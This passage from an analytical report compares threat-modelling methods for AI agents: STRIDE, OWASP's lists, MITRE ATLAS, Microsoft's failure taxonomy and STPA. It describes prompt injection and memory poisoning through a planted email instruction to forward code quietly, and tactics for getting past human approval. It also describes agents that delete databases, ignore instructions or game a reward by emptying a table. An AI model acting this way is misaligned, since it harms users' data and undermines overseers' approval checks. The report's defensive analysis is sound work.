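Separate labels also prevent some confusion. Baek and colleagues compare two published attacks that both affect an agent's reasoning. The hostile text arrives in a tool's output in one attack and in messages between agents in the other, so a filter on tool output would stop only the first.

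The taxonomy is limited as a way to anticipate incidents. Its labels do not record the order of events, so they cannot show that the assistant stored an instruction in one session and obeyed it in the next. Most of its families describe attacks, and it includes misaligned behaviour only where an adversary induced it, planted it or could exploit it. The emptying of the table violates one of the properties but therefore fits no obvious family. Baek and colleagues drew the families from research published up to 2026, so the taxonomy is partly a catalogue of known attacks. It also appeared too late to have anticipated most of the recorded incidents.

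A simpler extension might cover both the attack and the mistake. According to Bishop Fox, some organisations start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. To apply this assumption to the diagram, the analyst draws a trust boundary around the model and treats every request it outputs as untrusted. The analyst then has to ask what would happen if the model requested something nobody wanted, whatever the reason. For the office assistant, this would cover both the leaked price list and the emptied table. Microsoft also assumes that the model may misunderstand what people intend, and its recommended safeguards include minimal permissions and human approval for irreversible actions.

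The analyst still has to ask the right question at that boundary. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* treats the model's output as untrusted too, but its test is whether a value is safe to pass to the program that will execute it. A command to delete every row of an existing table contains no malicious characters and would pass. Recognising the command as dangerous requires knowing what the company uses the table for.

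### The number of candidate threats

Extending a diagram also makes the analysis longer. In STRIDE-per-element, a process has six candidate threats, a store or a flow has three, and an external entity has two:

Candidates = 6 × processes + 3 × (stores + flows) + 2 × entities

The office assistant has 6 × 4 + 3 × (4 + 18) + 2 × 2 = 94 candidate threats. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly eight hours. Checking all six kinds of threat on all 28 elements would give 168 candidates. The email-reading system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 entities, so the same formula gives 166 candidates. They examined only the parts that involve generative AI. Shostack says a typical diagram at Microsoft has between 10 and 150 elements, so the largest could easily have several hundred candidates.

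Many of the threats that architecture-based methods produce are unimportant. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* finds at least 18 threats in a tiny diagram and says that many or most of them aren't meaningful. A final list that included every candidate would have poor precision, so most of the work is deciding which ones matter.

The number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of elements, but flows can grow much faster in number than components. Connecting the office assistant to one more MCP server with its own data store adds a process, a store and four flows, or 21 candidates. Dividing the model's input into five labelled arrows adds 12 candidates. If every agent can message every other, 3 agents need 6 one-way flows and 10 agents need 90, which alone produce 270 candidates. Analysing the office assistant by interaction reduces the items to examine from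 28 elements to 18 interactions, but each interaction takes longer because the analyst considers three elements together.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE with threats specific to agents and uses AI models to identify threats from the architecture diagram. This saves time, but someone still has to judge whether each threat matters to the company.

None of these totals includes combinations. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when systems are joined, and that nobody can yet prove that components that are safe alone will be safe together. For example, the attack on Anthropic's Git server also required a second server with access to files. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs of tools and 720 possible sequences of three different tools, and STRIDE-per-element has no step for going through them. Analysts using MAESTRO are supposed to look for threats that cross layers, but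 beyond five kinds of threat and a few examples, it offers little guidance on how to search for them.

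## Threat-based catalogues

An analyst can learn about prompt injection from a catalogue of attacks, but not from a diagram of the office assistant. The catalogue's usefulness depends on whose experience went into it and how its compilers chose the entries.

### How compilers choose the entries

OWASP relies mostly on expert panels. For its December 2025 list, OWASP (2025) gathered input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies over more than a year. A review board with members from organisations such as the Alan Turing Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, then examined the result. A panel can weigh scattered evidence that no database contains, but its members may rank the risks that worry them above those that occur most often.

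Microsoft's taxonomy draws more heavily on red teaming. Microsoft started with failures that its AI Red Team had found in the company's own agents, then asked other teams to vet the list. A red team can show that an attack works on a real product, but because its job is to attack, it is less likely to discover mistakes an agent makes during ordinary work.

All the catalogues draw on published demonstrations of attacks. These demonstrations are fairly easy to check, since researchers usually describe an attack in enough detail for others to repeat it. But researchers have more reason to publish a new attack than to report how often an old one succeeds.

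The compilers also review one another's work. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, later sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic Top 10. Microsoft's taxonomy lists OWASP's agent threats among its influences. If both organisations include memory poisoning, that is weaker evidence of its importance than two independent lists would be.

### The Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025

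A community vote largely determined the ranking in OWASP's general list for language-model applications.

| Rank in 2025 | Risk | Example in the office assistant | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The assistant obeys a hidden line in an email | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | It tells one client what another pays | 2 |
| 3 | Supply chain | Its developer installs a library that somebody has tampered with | 4 |
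| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody plants false examples in the model's training data | 5 |
| 5 | Improper output handling | A server runs part of a file name as a command | 10 |
| 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can empty the customer table without approval | 3 |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | It reveals the developer's instructions | 8 |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Its search index returns files the employee may not see | 9 |
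| 9 | Misinformation | It invents a delivery date | 7 |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | A stranger's email sets off thousands of costly requests | 6 |

For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared the vote with incident data for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

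Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that defences are working. But Invicti also says the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which often leave out indirect prompt injection. The choice of data could therefore explain the low count, whether or not defences work.

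The largest disagreement in the other direction was over misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident data. This may mean that security experts underrate failures that need no attacker, such as a model giving a wrong answer. The 2026 entry also covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions, which matters more for agents than for chatbots.

But the result is hard to reconcile with the 100 GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled. They used the prompt injection label frequently and the misinformation label never. The two teams must have used very different records or applied the categories differently. Until someone explains the difference, the incident data are a weak basis for correcting the vote.

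### OWASP's threat list for agents

Tech Jack Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* counts 15 entries in the original agent threat list of February 2025. Version 1.1, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), appeared in December and has 17, numbered T1 to T17. The additions cover abuse of protocols such as MCP and supply chain compromise.

Despite its name, the OWASP list is not purely threat-based. OWASP designed a reference architecture for an agent and considered what the agent's memory, tools and planning would add to known risks. It also used earlier work by NIST, academics and vendors. It avoided formal methods such as STRIDE or MAESTRO, reasoning that they can put off newcomers.

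An analyst can apply the list by answering a series of questions about the agent, starting with whether it works out its own steps and then whether it relies on stored memory. For the office assistant, both answers are yes, which leads to five threats. The table adds tool misuse, which is relevant because the assistant can send mail and change data.

| Threat | In the office assistant | Safeguard OWASP recommends |
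|---|---|---|
| Goal manipulation (T6) | A hidden line redirects it to sending out the price list | A second model checks for departures from the task |
| Misaligned behaviour (T7) | It empties the live table to finish a clean-up | A person confirms high-risk actions |
| Untraceable actions (T8) | Nobody can tell who ordered a deletion | Signed logs that nobody can alter |
| Memory poisoning (T1) | The forwarding instruction stays in its notes | Checks on what enters memory |
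| Cascading hallucination (T5) | It notes down a wrong discount and repeats it for months | A second check before critical decisions |
| Tool misuse (T2) | It sends the price list with its own mail tool | A check on each request before a tool runs |

Three of the 17 threats apply only to systems with several agents, which leaves 14 to check for this assistant, compared with the 94 candidates that STRIDE-per-element produced. The catalogue is quicker to use, and it makes the price-list attack easy to find, whereas STRIDE made it hard to see. The entries for goal manipulation, memory poisoning and tool misuse all describe that attack. This overlap inflates any count of risks, but it gives the developer three places to stop the attack.

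The shorter list is also less precise about where threats arise. "Tool misuse" applies to every tool the assistant has, so the analyst must work out which combinations are dangerous. OWASP leaves general software threats to its other guides. The entry on code execution (T11) mainly concerns code that the AI generates, so an analyst using only this list might overlook the file name that contains a second command. Such flaws dominate the advisories for MCP software.

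### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP's December 2025 list condenses its agent guidance into ten categories. The definitions below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Sotiropoulos and colleagues named the cases when they introduced the list.

| Category | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective | EchoLeak |
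| Tool misuse | The agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous request, excessive permissions or poisoned input | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks credentials | – |
| Supply chain | A compromised tool, prompt or plugin changes what the agent does | An exploit of GitHub's MCP server |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT, an open-source agent |
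| Memory and context poisoning | Somebody corrupts stored information | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| Insecure communication between agents | Somebody forges, intercepts or alters messages | – |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and tools | – |
| Exploitation of human trust | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | – |
| Rogue agents | An agent drifts from its task, or somebody compromises it, and it does harm beyond its intended scope | The Replit deletion |

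Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the entries to respond to what had already gone wrong, and six of the ten categories include a named case. Their claim that "these are not theoretical risks" is true of the Replit deletion but less clearly true of EchoLeak, which was a demonstration. The four categories without a named case might be the closest the list comes to predictions, but they are also some of the broadest. "Cascading failures", for example, would fit almost any fault that spreads.

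### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations put together in 2020. ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a system, keeping access or taking data out. MITRE supports the catalogue with case studies, some from real attacks and others from researchers' exercises.

This arrangement helps an analyst see an attack as a sequence. In the price-list example, the outsider gets in through the email, keeps access through the instruction in the assistant's notes, and takes the data out through the mail tool. ATLAS lists memory poisoning as technique AML.T0080, as Microsoft notes in an article on attacks against AI assistants' memories. A developer could limit the attack to a single month's price list by keeping the instruction out of the notes, or prevent it altogether by blocking mail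 to unknown addresses.

For the emptied customer table, ATLAS gives the analyst no obvious place to start, because no attacker had an aim.

### Microsoft's forecast

Microsoft's taxonomy is the closest thing in this field to a forecast that somebody later checked. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), the first version, lists 27 failure modes. It classifies 17 of them as "existing", meaning that people had already seen them in other AI systems. Only the other ten, which were new to agents, are forecasts in the strict sense, although Microsoft later called this version "largely forward-looking".

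Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning, one of the existing modes, on an email assistant much like the one in the running example. An attacker's email contained a plausible question to a colleague about software documentation and a request that future emails about the company's code go "quietly" to an outside address. The assistant, which could decide for itself what to remember, stored the request. The team then sent it 30 ordinary emails, 10 of which concerned the code and called for a reply.

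The assistant forwarded 4 of the 10 emails. The other attempts failed because it hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the team changed the assistant's instructions to encourage it to check, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. Ten emails are too few for a precise estimate (a 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from about 12% to 74%), but the new instructions clearly caused the increase. This is awkward for developers, because changing the instructions was an ordinary attempt to make the assistant more useful. Unrelated emails went through normally, so an employee might not have noticed anything wrong.

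### The seven additions in version 2

After a year of attacking deployed agents, Microsoft published version 2 of its taxonomy in June 2026, adding seven failure modes. Some were missing from version 1, while others describe an existing entry more precisely. A reasonable test of whether a failure mode is new is whether a developer who had followed version 1 carefully would still have lacked the necessary safeguard.

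| Added in version 2 | Closest entry in version 1 | What is new | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Indirect prompt injection | Instructions hidden in images or in text too small for people to read | Omission |
| Capability disclosure | None | The agent reveals its tools, or the rules for when it asks for approval | Omission |
| Supply chain compromise | Tool compromise | Malicious instructions in components from public registries | Partial omission |
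| Session context contamination | Memory poisoning | Material from early in a session skews later steps | Partial omission |
| Goal hijacking | Agent compromise | An attacker redirects the goal without taking over the agent | Refinement |
| Trust escalation between agents | Agent impersonation | An agent exaggerates its permissions to another | Refinement |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Tool compromise | Details specific to MCP and similar protocols | Refinement |

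Computer-use agents operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Microsoft acknowledges that version 1 had no meaningful precedent for visual attacks on them. Version 1 did warn that instructions could arrive through any data source, which in principle includes a screenshot, but a developer who responded by filtering incoming text would have left screenshots unchecked.

Version 1 omitted capability disclosure partly because its compilers left out weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, unless agents made them worse. OWASP had listed system prompt leakage five months earlier, so the general idea was already known. Microsoft now argues that agents do make capability disclosure worse, because an attacker who knows an agent's tools and approval rules can plan around them. Its testers often got this information by asking the agent.

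Version 1 came closer to anticipating supply-chain incidents. In its example of tool compromise, an attacker rewrites a plugin to send documents to the attacker's address. Protecting the plugin's code could prevent this, but a developer could still install a new tool whose description contains malicious instructions. Version 2 recommends scanning descriptions for hidden instructions, verifying where components came from, and pinning their versions so that they can't change unnoticed.

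Session contamination is also only partly new. An outsider might tell the office assistant that the price list is a public document, then ask for a copy three messages later. Neither message looks like an attack, and nothing has to enter the assistant's long-term notes, so the controls that version 1 recommended for stored memory could miss it. Microsoft found that detection requires looking at the whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do.

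A careful reader of version 1 would have learned less from the other three additions. Version 1 already described attacks that alter an agent's intent, and Microsoft added goal hijacking mainly to separate the attacker's aim from the means. Version 1 also recommended giving every agent its own identity and permissions, and version 2 adds cryptographic proof. The MCP entry includes one new mechanism, in which a malicious server changes how the agent uses trusted servers. Much of the rest of the entry overlaps with supply chain compromise, since poisoned tool descriptions appear under both.

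By this test, version 1 missed two of the seven entries completely and two partly. Another reader might classify one or two differently, but counting all seven as failed predictions would be too harsh.

### Which predictions came true

Microsoft's testers most consistently exploited ways around human approval. Version 1 had described a person giving in after a flood of requests, and the testers succeeded with this tactic. They also persuaded agents to skip the approval step when the model decided when to ask, and they split harmful actions into steps that each looked minor. In several tests, an outside input led to serious consequences without further human action after the agent had started.

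Another version 1 entry already covered uninformative approval messages. In its example, an agent asks whether it may send an email but doesn't mention the recipients or the sensitive attachment. Version 2 recommends generating the approval message from the actual tool request instead of the agent's own description. In the office assistant example, the employee would then see the stranger's address and the name of the price list.

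In Microsoft's tests, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning also succeeded very often, frequently together. Injection through outside content remained the most reliable way into a system, even though the products' developers presumably knew about it. This casts doubt on Invicti's suggestion that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

All three of these modes came from the "existing" part of version 1. The six new security modes, such as slipping a malicious agent into a group, all concern systems with several agents, and none is among Microsoft's highlighted findings. The testers may have seen few such systems, or the attacks may have failed. The evidence for Microsoft's forecasting is therefore stronger for familiar attacks that it extended to agents than for the new attacks it proposed.

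Even the successes warrant some caution. Microsoft was checking its own list against its own tests, and testers who have "bypass of human approval" on their list are likely to try it. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts or systems "very high frequency" is based on. It says the tests falsified some predictions but doesn't identify them in its announcement. A more convincing check would use outside testers who hadn't seen the list and would report the result for every entry.

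Red teaming also leaves much of version 1 unexamined. Eleven of its 27 entries concern safety rather than security, including misread instructions and the loss of skills in an organisation that delegates too much. Attack exercises are a poor way to measure how often these happen. All seven additions describe something an attacker does or could use.

### Prediction and record-keeping

Much of a threat-based catalogue records attacks that are already known, such as indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated this attack in February 2023 by hiding instructions in a web page that Microsoft's Bing chatbot read. OWASP published its agent threat list two years later. Microsoft published its taxonomy two months after that and classed the attack as existing.

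Yet both lists came out before EchoLeak and anticipated it by recording the type of attack. A developer who had read either list in April would have known that an email could contain instructions that an office assistant might follow. Developers building agents mainly need a catalogue to warn them of such attacks, since few follow the research closely enough to learn about them directly.

This works only if compilers can write the entry and developers can act on it after a demonstration and before an attack. Supply chains are a less encouraging example. In early 2025 OWASP decided that its general entry on supply chains was sufficient and did not add a separate one for agents. By December it had added one, with the GitHub exploit as the standard example. Microsoft similarly added its supply-chain entry after a security audit and other checks had found problems in OpenClaw, including 336 malicious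 plugins in its marketplace.

Catalogues have more trouble with failures that nobody has a reason to demonstrate, such as an agent misunderstanding a request.

### Gaps in OWASP's multi-agent guide

One approach derives risks from how agents might interact, without waiting for incidents. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) used research on groups of agents to look for gaps in the April 2025 guide. They propose 17 further threat classes and judge that the guide omits ten of them and partly covers the other seven.

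As described, about 14 of the 17 could happen without an outside attacker. In goal drift, for example, one agent passes a task to a second, which restates it for a third, and the meaning shifts a little each time. An agent that checks another's work may accept everything because both are rewarded for finished tasks. A safeguard can also cause the failure, as when a security filter removes a detail from a database query and the shortened query returns sensitive records.

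The guide concentrates on attackers and does omit these things, but some of the criticism is too strong because OWASP's agent threat list, which the guide builds on, fills some of the gaps. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt write that OWASP treats hallucinations as isolated events, but the current version of the list describes false information spreading from agent to agent under "cascading hallucination". They also report that inherited roles in delegation are not covered, but the same list mentions role inheritance under "privilege compromise".

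The proposed classes also overlap. If a planning agent gives vague instructions, a second agent invents a function to carry them out, and a third approves the result, that single event could count as reasoning collapse, hallucinated inference or misplaced trust. The classes come from research and plausible scenarios, so they show that the guide is incomplete but not how much damage the missing failures cause.

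### Mistakes filed under attack headings

The agentic Top 10 can include failures without an attacker, mostly under tool misuse and rogue agents. This breadth helped Kumar and colleagues match every registry record within the list's scope. A developer needs to know whether the heading an incident matches also leads to a useful safeguard.

Whether a threat-based catalogue anticipates an incident depends on which heading the failure falls under. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* describes a developer who asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache in December 2025. The assistant deleted the whole drive. Adversa AI files this under tool misuse, whose definition includes ambiguous requests and excessive permissions. The assistant could resolve the ambiguity by asking what "cache" covers, or the developer could limit its permissions so that it can delete files only inside the project's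 folder.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the Replit deletion under rogue agents, next to misalignment and concealment. The two events arguably belong in separate categories, since the Replit agent reportedly ignored clear instructions, while Google's assistant misread a vague one. But the term "rogue" draws attention to the agent's conduct rather than its access. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* recommends verified identities, scores for trustworthy behaviour and emergency shutdown switches for rogue agents. These measures might not stop the office assistant from emptying the customer table, because it would be using its proper identity, might have a good trust score, and could finish before anyone shut it down.

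OWASP's documents also differ on whether tool misuse requires an attacker. The agent threat list defines tool misuse as something attackers cause by manipulating the agent, but the Top 10 that OWASP released alongside version 1.1 also allows for an ambiguous request as the cause. Under the threat list, the emptied table would have to count as misaligned behaviour (T7). T7 mentions misinterpreted goals and recommends human confirmation for high-risk actions, which could well have saved the table. But it excludes behaviour caused only by random error, and its longer description begins with attackers. On the four-step scale, one scorer might give it a 3 and another a 1.

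Version 1 of Microsoft's taxonomy is much clearer. Under "misinterpretation of instructions", Bryan and colleagues describe a user discussing one database record who tells the agent to "get rid of it". The agent deletes the entire table. Another entry describes an agent that deletes existing records to make room for new ones, because its objective is to keep adding them. The first example is close enough to the emptied customer table to score a 2. It doesn't score a 3 because the entry includes no safeguard of its own, and developers would have to work out for themselves how the document's general advice, such as limiting the tools available in certain circumstances, applies to it.

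Version 2 added a suitable safeguard as part of its defence against attackers who wear down the person giving approval. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or affect a lot of data, with software rather than the model deciding when to ask. With the office assistant, a request to remove three duplicate customers would go through normally, while a request to delete every row would wait for approval from a person who can see how many rows would be deleted.

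## Hazard-based methods

Hazard-based methods should be better suited to failures with no attacker, such as the emptied customer table, because the analyst starts from the loss and considers anything that could cause it.

### A list of accidents from 2016

Lists of AI accidents are older than today's agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five research problems connected with accidents, by which they meant unintended harm that results from poor design. Their main example was a cleaning robot, but all five problems could affect an office assistant that removes duplicate customers:

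- Negative side effects: deleting a duplicate also deletes the orders attached to it.
- Reward hacking: developers score the assistant by how few duplicates remain, and it empties the table.
- Scalable oversight: the employee has no time to check 5,000 deletions.
- Unsafe exploration: the assistant tries an unfamiliar command on the live table to see what happens.
- Distributional shift: the assistant learned on test databases, where deletion is harmless, and behaves the same way on the live one.

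The list predates every incident in the registry, so nobody could have written it to fit them. But its entries are broad, and many of the remedies were research ideas, such as penalising a system for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. A developer who read it in 2025 would have known to worry about side effects, but would still have had to work out that the delete command could cause them. Most matches with agent incidents would probably score 1 on the four-step scale.

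### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding such places in a particular system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the accident theory behind it. The *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. The emptied customer table is an accident of this kind.

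The analyst first names the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is an outcome the company will not accept, such as the permanent disappearance of customer records. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. In this example, the hazard could be that records the company needs are missing from the live table. If the company keeps each backup for 30 days, it has up to 30 days to notice the hazard before it becomes a loss. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, consider this delay an important advantage of thinking in hazards, because it gives engineers time to react.

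The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The employee controls the assistant through requests. The assistant controls the database through commands to the MCP server, which returns search results and the number of rows changed. Each controller also has a picture of what it controls, which may be wrong. For example, the employee may believe that the assistant is working on a test copy. If the assistant reports only that the clean-up is finished, the diagram has no feedback arrow to the employee for the number of records deleted.

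In the third step, the analyst takes each command, or control action, and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example for "delete customer records" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant leaves a duplicate that contains an old bank account |
| Wrongly given | It deletes records that are not duplicates |
| Badly timed or out of order | It deletes a duplicate before copying its orders to the record that stays |
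| Wrong duration | It keeps deleting after the employee has withdrawn the request |

Leaving a duplicate in place destroys nothing, so it counts as unsafe only if the company has also listed a loss such as paying refunds into a closed account. The results of the third step therefore depend heavily on the losses listed in the first step.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a correct command might not have the intended effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort them by the part of the control loop that goes wrong. For the wrongly given deletion, the scenarios and safeguards might be:

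| What goes wrong | Loss scenario | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's decision | It takes "clear out the duplicates" as permission to empty the table and rebuild it | Software holds any deletion of more than 20 records until a person approves it |
| The feedback it receives | The search tool returns names only, so two customers called Maria Silva look like one | The tool also returns customer numbers |
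| The path of the command | The MCP server drops the condition that limits the deletion | The database rejects deletions without a condition |
| The database | Deleting a customer automatically deletes all linked invoices | The database hides deleted records for 30 days before removing them |

None of these scenarios needs an attacker. The first would have scored 3 on the four-step scale if the analyst had written it down beforehand, compared with 1 for the STRIDE entry. But this example was written with hindsight, so it only illustrates the procedure.

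### Adding attackers with STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Leveson described in 2013, extends the method to security. The analyst uses the same losses, control structure and unsafe actions, but also considers how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe action. For example, an outsider could put an order to delete records in an email that the agent reads, alter the search tool so that every customer looks like a duplicate, or send commands directly to an MCP server that requires no login.

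This makes it easier to see where one safeguard covers both attacks and mistakes. The approval rule for large deletions helps against both the hidden instruction and the misread request. It helps against the outsider who bypasses the assistant only if the company enforces it at the database. But an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection may not think of the email, and the control structure does not show that the server runs part of a file name as a command. STPA-Sec users therefore still need a catalogue of attacks and someone who can find coding flaws.

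Williams and Clark (2019) took a related approach at Sandia National Laboratories. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* combines STPA with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An ordinary fault tree for the water supply of a hypothetical nuclear plant gave 36 combinations. Adding unsafe control actions raised the total to 256, of which 100 involved only bad commands and no broken hardware. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the combinations, so a security team could give them less attention. The results were not checked against a real attack, and the total rose partly because combinations multiply quickly as events are added.

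### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to the user's colleagues.

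Doshi and colleagues first list the people affected, including coworkers who never use the agent. They then identify possible losses of what each person values and work out which behaviour could cause them. For the calendar agent, this produced two requirements. Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user allows it, and everyone invited must hear about the change promptly. The second covers the agent's failure to act, which a list of attacks could easily omit.

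They turned both requirements into rules that software could enforce without relying on the model's judgement. An event's details must be kept from anyone not attending it, and the email tool may not receive data that must be kept from the recipient. After each change, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

To test the rules, the team described the agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose analysis tool searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The tool quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but it found none once the team added the rules, which still let the agent reschedule meetings. The guarantee applies only to the Alloy model, because the team had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls. It also depends on correct labels. If a calendar server marks the medical appointment as public, the rule will let the details through.

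Doshi and colleagues' adaptation of STPA goes directly from losses to behaviours, without a control-structure diagram or a check of the four ways an action can be unsafe. It is therefore better evidence for starting from losses than for STPA as a whole. They mention an attack in which an agent leaked private data from GitHub, but they did not test whether their process would have predicted that incident or any other.

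### A coding agent inside an AI company

In June, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) published a much broader analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which studied a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. They modelled a generic company from public documents and applied three methods to it.

| Method | What the team examined | What it produced |
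|---|---|---|
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Published safety policies and laws | About 50 gaps and inconsistencies |
| STPA | Commands and feedback between a safety team, an engineer, the agent and the code | Eight hazards, with unsafe actions and scenarios |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Normal variation in six activities, such as code review | Four ways in which safeguards can weaken although nothing fails |

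The STECA analysis found that the public documents name someone who may widen an agent's deployment but nobody who may narrow it, and nobody responsible for four important tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing the agent. A company may well have assigned these tasks internally, so the gaps are mainly questions for an outside auditor to ask.

One unsafe action in the STPA is a stop command that reaches the agent after the harm. The warning may reach the safety team late, or the team's procedure may take too long. Carlucci and colleagues started from the companies' published descriptions of monitoring, which include a 30-minute delay. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in about nine seconds. Monitoring of this kind can help a company learn from such a deletion, but preventing one requires a check before the command runs.

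The FRAM results concern slower changes. For instance, when a company installs a new model, its monitoring may still be set up for the old one. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code may also confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. A list of broken components would include neither problem. However, FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so these results do not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

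Carlucci and colleagues did not compare their results with incidents, and they state that they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. They judged the plausibility of their own FRAM patterns and discarded two, one because existing safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Neither this analysis nor the calendar study can show how many real agent failures STPA would anticipate.

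### Tests in safety engineering

Engineers in other industries have tested STPA against known accidents and against analyses made with older methods, including fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Microsoft used FMEA, which examines a system part by part, for its taxonomy.

| Test | Who applied STPA | Compared with | Did they know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), 2013 | Two MIT researchers | Five other methods | No |
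| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 2021 | NRC staff on an STPA course | What the original designers had missed | No |
| Loviisa nuclear plant, 2025 | One engineer | The plant's existing risk model | Unclear |
| Darlington nuclear plant, 2012 | One master's student | An existing FMEA | Unclear |
| Japanese space cargo vehicle, 2011 | MIT and the Japanese space agency | Existing fault trees | Unclear |
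| Google, published 2024 | Google's engineers | No other method | Yes, in the published example |

EPRI, a research body for the electricity industry, ran the test most relevant to anticipation. Its engineers described it at a meeting whose transcript is NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). The case was a pump that injects cooling water into a reactor in an emergency, driven by a steam turbine. During a routine test, operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself down. It did the same when they tried again. The cause was a sequence of events:

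1. A closed steam valve leaked, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute.
2. The control room displayed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed, so the operators did not know this.
3. When they pressed the button, the turbine reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before the controller had received the signal that somebody wanted it to start.
4. The controller was designed to stop a turbine that speeds up without such a signal, so it closed another valve.

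Bruce Geddes of the EPRI team told the committee that everything had behaved as designed. A committee member pointed out that the leaking valve had not. The designers had expected valves to leak, but they had missed that a leak could make the protective software block a genuine start.

Geddes gave a block diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine at MIT without telling them what had happened. About three days later they returned a list of things that could make the system misbehave, including the real cause. This is a proper test of anticipation, but it covers only one event. The transcript does not give the length of the list, so we cannot calculate the list's precision. Thomas was also an unusually skilled analyst who later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and people who already knew the cause had chosen the diagram.

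The comparison with the other methods is harder to assess. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, reports that only STPA led analysts to the accident, but the source is a primer by Leveson and colleagues. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides, calls the exercise a blind study of multiple methods, but Geddes's account establishes only that the STPA analysts worked blind. If the other teams had less time or skill, their failure to find the cause may have had little to do with their methods. Williams and Clark report a more cautious conclusion from EPRI's research, that no single method was adequate for digital hazards.

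The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, later held seminars and workshops on STPA for a much larger group of 59 staff (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*). Participants applied STPA to real systems, first individually and then in randomly assigned groups of two to eight. Nobody told them about the flaws that had later caused problems in those systems. Every group identified real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked or considered only superficially.

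This result is encouraging, because the analysts were beginners and did not know the answers. But the exercises used systems in which the usual methods had already missed something, so those methods could not do well. The participants also knew they were looking for design flaws, and they could question an expert facilitator about the method. A fair comparison would have had a second group analyze the same systems using FMEA, with the same amount of help. Thomas, who led the project, had an obvious interest in STPA's success. The project also left out cybersecurity, so it provides no evidence about STPA-Sec.

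The Loviisa study in Finland came to a less favourable conclusion. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) analysed the backup cooling for a spent nuclear fuel pool. The plant's existing FMEA covered 27 components and 40 ways they could fail, and its risk model included four operator errors. Koivisto's STPA covered all of these, a recall of 100% against the existing model, and described the operator errors in more detail.

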